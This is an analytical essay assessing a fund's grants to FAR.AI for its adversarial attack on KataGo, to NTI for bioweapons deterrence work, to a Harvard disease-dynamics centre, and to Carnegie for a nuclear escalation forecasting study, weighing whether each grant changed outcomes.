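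The smaller grant came first, by about five months. If Open Philanthropy would have paid for the cluster anyway, the smaller grant only let the laboratory start sooner. Its effect was considerably greater if having a cluster and early results helped persuade Open Philanthropy to make the larger grant. The first possibility seems more likely, since both funders were interested in the same researchers at nearly the same time and five months is little time to buy hardware, hire students and produce results.

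### FAR.AI

The fund also gave FAR.AI $100,000 in 2023, and Longview's 2024 report lists the result as "Found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI". The grant was probably part of a December 2023 round. FAR.AI was not among the five August recipients, and the grant is missing from Giving What We Can's list of the fund's grants up to August 2023. A copy of Longview's fund page on Granted AI, a directory of grants, refers to a separate report for December 2023.

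FAR.AI began in July 2022 and had 12 full-time staff by the end of 2023. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the organisation said it had enough money to hire one or two more technical staff over the next year but wanted to hire up to five, so it had an obvious use for $100,000.

The vulnerabilities were in programs that play the board game Go. Researchers including FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The opponent won almost every game by causing KataGo to make serious blunders, even though it was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. A system can evidently be superhuman on average and still have weaknesses that an attacker can reliably exploit.

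The team had already presented this attack at a machine learning conference in the summer of 2023. If Longview made its grant in December, the grant cannot have paid for the discovery. It could have supported the follow-up work, in which FAR.AI tried several defences and found that newly trained attackers could still get past them.

Here too, a bigger funder gave support before and after the grant. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024) records $2.16 million over three years on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, after earlier support in July 2023.

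## The biosecurity and nuclear grants: reasons and results

The other $232,000 of the August 2023 round went to two biosecurity projects and one on nuclear war. All three recipients were established institutions with other funding, so the value of these grants depends heavily on what the recipients would have done without them.

### NTI: discouraging states from building biological weapons

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, works on nuclear and biological dangers. Longview restricted its $100,000 to one project, in which NTI would hold a workshop for experts and draw up recommendations on how to discourage states from developing or using biological weapons. Most of the money was for the workshop, and a smaller part was for staff.

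The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no system for monitoring or enforcement. Vaccine research uses much of the same knowledge and equipment as a weapons programme, so outsiders struggle to tell the two apart. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024), the essay collection that came out of the project, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif of NTI cite a study of 44 countries that had come under suspicion since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three had only considered one, and 18 had probably never had one.

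States can afford scientists and laboratories, so NTI wanted to change their intentions. In a 2023 paper that Giving What We Can recommended to donors, Yassif and two colleagues had proposed more transparency about what laboratories do, better methods of tracing an attack to its source, and clearer penalties for breaking the ban. These tactics depend on each other, since the threat of punishment deters little if nobody can identify the culprit.

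Longview said it made the grant because NTI had run similar projects well and because this was probably the most promising work that NTI's biosecurity programme would not otherwise have money for. NTI's very best projects may already have had funders, so Longview looked for the best one that still lacked money.

That is the right thing to look for, but outsiders can't easily check it. A charity usually knows better than its donors which projects it would pay for anyway, and it has an incentive to present a good project as unfunded. NTI's biosecurity programme was also well funded, having received over $20.4 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki page *Nuclear Threat Initiative*.

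### The dispute over NTI's reserves

Shortly before the grants report came out, Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, which rates charities for donors, published *SoGive rates Open Phil funded charity NTI too rich*, a post advising most donors not to give to NTI. Joshi wrote that NTI had about $85 million in net assets at the end of 2021 and spent around $20 million a year. SoGive normally rates a charity "too rich" if it holds more than 18 months' spending without a plan for the money, and NTI held over four years' worth.

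NTI had told SoGive that it aimed to keep three to five years' spending in reserve in case fundraising failed. On a call in May 2023, its fundraising staff said some of the money was left over from earlier work and that Warren Buffett, a major donor, had let NTI keep it. They also said that in the previous year NTI had spent more than it raised, but they would not share a forecast showing the reserves falling. NTI replied publicly that the post contained many errors, but did not identify any. It also said that long-term work needs a strong financial base.

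In a footnote to the grants report, Giving What We Can responded that the reserves were "not directly relevant" to the grant's merit because the grant was restricted to work that was unlikely to go ahead without it. The fund took no view on whether Joshi was right about the reserves.

Joshi partly agreed. He thought that a substantial restricted donation would probably lead to more activity, even at a charity with too much money. But he warned that a restriction can have no real effect. If NTI would otherwise have paid for the workshop itself, the grant just adds $100,000 to its reserves. This could be worse than displacing another funder, which would at least spend the money it saved on something else. One commenter argued that reserves do get spent eventually, so donors lose only time. But NTI had told SoGive in writing that it didn't expect to use the money.

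The restriction only determines which of NTI's bills the grant pays, so by itself it is very little help in judging the main question, whether the workshop would have happened anyway. The reserves are evidence about that. NTI could certainly have afforded the workshop, because $100,000 was less than two days of its spending. But an organisation that wants to keep several years' money in the bank may well expect its staff to raise funds for each new project. Longview's claim is plausible, but Giving What We Can offered no evidence for it and was too quick to dismiss the reserves as evidence.

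### Did the grant shape the Biological Weapons Convention?

NTI held the workshop on 29 and 30 November 2023, a week before a meeting on the convention in Geneva. Academics, diplomats, biosecurity experts and government policymakers attended. They discussed ideas including an international tribunal for biological weapons, rewards and protection for people who report violations, and a fund in which every state would deposit a share of its GDP as a guarantee of good behaviour. They thought transparency would help most before an attack, while tracing and punishment would help most after one.

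The published meeting report is closer to a list of options than a set of recommendations, since it doesn't rank the ideas or estimate their costs. The participants agreed on some next steps, and NTI carried out the first by publishing the essay collection, which acknowledges Longview's support.

Some of the collection's ten essays challenge NTI's own framework. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that the worst pandemic weapons would be useless to almost any state, because the disease would also kill its own leaders and citizens. They argue that telling governments this might work better than threatening them with penalties, since a government willing to run that risk is unlikely to worry about a tribunal. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises the popular idea of deterring attackers with good biological defences. She points out that those defences are generally weak, so relying on them could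 make the weapons look more attractive.

This is a respectable return on $100,000 in a field with little serious writing on the subject. But it falls well short of Longview Philanthropy's summary of the result, "Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention". Longview's report was online by 4 December 2024, at least a week before NTI launched the essays on 11 December. Five of the authors spoke at the launch, which was held alongside a meeting of the convention's working group in Geneva.

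Member states had set up that working group in 2022 to propose ways of strengthening the convention. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) explained that they would be only halfway through the effort by the end of December 2024. The group was due to meet again in August 2025, when NTI planned two more side events (NTI, 2025). The 2023 workshop may have influenced some of the diplomats who attended, but there is no sign that the convention had changed. A fair summary would have been that the workshop contributed ideas to discussions about the convention.

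NTI also presented proposals on transparency in Geneva that December, some of them practical, such as trial site visits in which inspectors collect samples. The proposals came from a separate workshop in autumn 2024, and nothing connects that workshop to the fund's grant.

### An administrator at Harvard

The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, at Harvard's T.H. Chan School of Public Health, studies how infectious diseases spread. The fund gave $80,000 towards the salary of Laurie Coe, the center's Director of Research and Administration. Longview called the post a "force multiplier", meaning that a good administrator makes everyone else's research more productive.

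Longview had reviewed the centre's work several times and thought highly of it. Giving What We Can mentioned the centre's early research on human challenge trials for COVID-19, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The centre also trained epidemiologists who went on to work for the US government. Its director, Marc Lipsitch, spent about a quarter of his time advising the outbreak forecasting centre he had helped to found at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

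Most of the centre's money came from the US government and large foundations, which generally restricted it to direct research. Such grants pay for a particular study and the people who work on it, so they usually don't cover staff who support many studies.

Universities get some money for shared costs. Harvard Magazine, in *What Research Is at Risk in Harvard’s Federal Funding Cuts?* (2025), reported that the government had on average reimbursed about 60% of Harvard's overhead costs. But that money also has to pay for equipment and buildings, so a research centre can't count on it to fund a particular salary.

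This makes displacement less likely than it was at NTI, because funders whose rules prevent them from paying for a post have no money to withdraw from it when someone else pays. The centre had at least one other possible source of funding, since Open Philanthropy separately recommended $190,000 to support it.

The productivity argument is also reasonable. At a centre that spends $4 million a year on research, for example, an administrator who raises output by 2% adds $80,000 worth of work. But the gain is spread over everything the centre does, so a donor who cares mainly about the most catastrophic pandemics also pays for help with ordinary epidemiology.

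In 2024, Longview summarised the grant as having "Supplemented research funding for GCBRs", or global catastrophic biological risks. This describes the payment but not its results, such as whether Coe stayed in the post or what the centre managed to do because of her. Donors could also take it to mean that the money had paid for research, when the whole case for the grant was that research money was easier to find.

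The centre's main source of money became much less secure in 2025. After Harvard rejected demands from the Trump administration, the White House withdrew $2.2 billion in federal grants. In May, more than 130 researchers at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lost federal funding. The school got 59% of its operating revenue from the government and other outside sponsors, according to the New York Times story *Federal cuts become ‘all consuming’ at Harvard’s public health school* (2025). By June the government had terminated every direct federal grant at the school, according to the school's *‘Losing a future’*.

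The Harvard Crimson reported in *Harvard's Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?* (2025) that Harvard set aside an extra $250 million for research and that the federal money was back by November. By then some researchers had let staff go. These accounts cover the school or the whole university, so they don't show how much the centre lost, but its dependence on government money must have left it badly exposed. The centre survived, and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics* (2026), last updated in October 2026, still lists it as one of the school's research centres.

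### Carnegie: how a crisis becomes a nuclear war

The smallest grant, $52,000, went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. James Acton and Jamie Kwong planned workshops where experts would work out how a conflict could escalate to nuclear war, estimate how likely each route was and compare ways to reduce the danger. Longview chose the project because it addressed the worst nuclear risks directly and because policymakers took the team's work seriously.

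The grant almost certainly helped pay for *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Kwong, Bartoux and Acton. They thank the US and UK foundations of Effective Ventures for funding and Longview for arranging it. They don't name the Longtermism Fund, but Effective Ventures was the legal entity behind both Longview and Giving What We Can, and the project matches the one in the grants report. The grant probably didn't cover the whole cost, since Longview also found other money for the project.

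Acton's team ran three one-day workshops in 2024 on possible US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. In each workshop, participants considered four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. In one, North Korea fires at allied aircraft after the United States announces plans to station nuclear weapons in South Korea. An allied strike kills 12 North Korean soldiers, and North Korean missiles then kill 13 people at an air base.

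The participants estimated how likely each crisis was to climb a ladder of six levels:

| Level | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The initial crisis |
| 1 | 100 more deaths |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state |

For each level, they estimated the chance that a crisis that reached it would escalate to the next. They could also add jumps, such as from an alert straight to an attack on a US state. They discussed how escalation might happen but did not share their estimates, to avoid anchoring on one another's.

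If a crisis escalates one level at a time, the chance of reaching the top is the product of the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets a 1 in 100,000 chance of all-out war, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step therefore becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the chance of all-out war.

The actual disagreements were even larger. For one of the China scenarios, one participant's estimates implied about a 1 in 11 chance of all-out war, and another's implied a chance lower by a factor of about 10<sup>20</sup>. The researchers accept that differences between the tiniest estimates mean little, but even after they set aside the most extreme answers, the estimates for all-out war differed by many orders of magnitude. The spread was so wide that they could not tell whether a crisis with North Korea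 was more dangerous than one with Russia or China. A participant's field of expertise was unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was.

Participants were also surprisingly sure of how escalation would happen. There are 16 possible routes from the initial crisis to the top level. On average, each participant's estimates implied a 70–75% chance that all-out war, if it occurred, would follow the route they rated most likely. Yet they disagreed about the most likely route in every scenario, picking five to eight different ones. Most had stressed in discussion how hard it was to know.

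The researchers also quote several of other people's estimates. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in autumn 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. In March 2022, eight forecasters estimated the chance of a person in London dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion. Nuño Sempere, who had criticised the fund's legibility bar, co-published that forecast.

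The Carnegie project set out to develop a common understanding of escalation and found that none existed. That finding is useful if the alternative is a president relying on a single figure of 50%. The researchers recommend that leaders ask for the range of estimates behind any such figure, and ask each adviser which route to nuclear war seems most likely. Longview accurately summarized the result, writing that the project "Revealed escalation risks are highly uncertain". Matthew Gentzel, one of Longview's nuclear grantmakers, is listed as a participant, so Longview also had some first-hand knowledge of the work.

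The comparison of remedies was less successful. The researchers calculated how much a 1% cut in the chance of each step would reduce the chance of all-out war. Cuts to the last steps on the ladder had the largest effect, but participants struggled to suggest practical ways of preventing those steps. They mostly proposed familiar measures such as hotlines and changes to US nuclear policy, and the researchers admitted that forecasting had done little to advance that debate.

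The ranking is also fragile because it depends entirely on jumps between levels, which participants could leave out. If a crisis could only climb one level at a time, a 1% cut at any step would reduce the final risk by 1%. The researchers made the jumps optional to keep the task manageable, and acknowledge that this may have biased people towards step-by-step escalation.

They did find one more promising target, stopping an adversary from putting its nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis. The participants' estimates implied a 40–45% chance that an alert, if there was one, would come before 100 people had died. This figure was fairly consistent across the three workshops, and governments can study real alerts from past crises. But each workshop had considered a different adversary, so the researchers could not separate differences between countries from differences between groups of experts.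 With hindsight, they would have given all three groups the same four scenarios.
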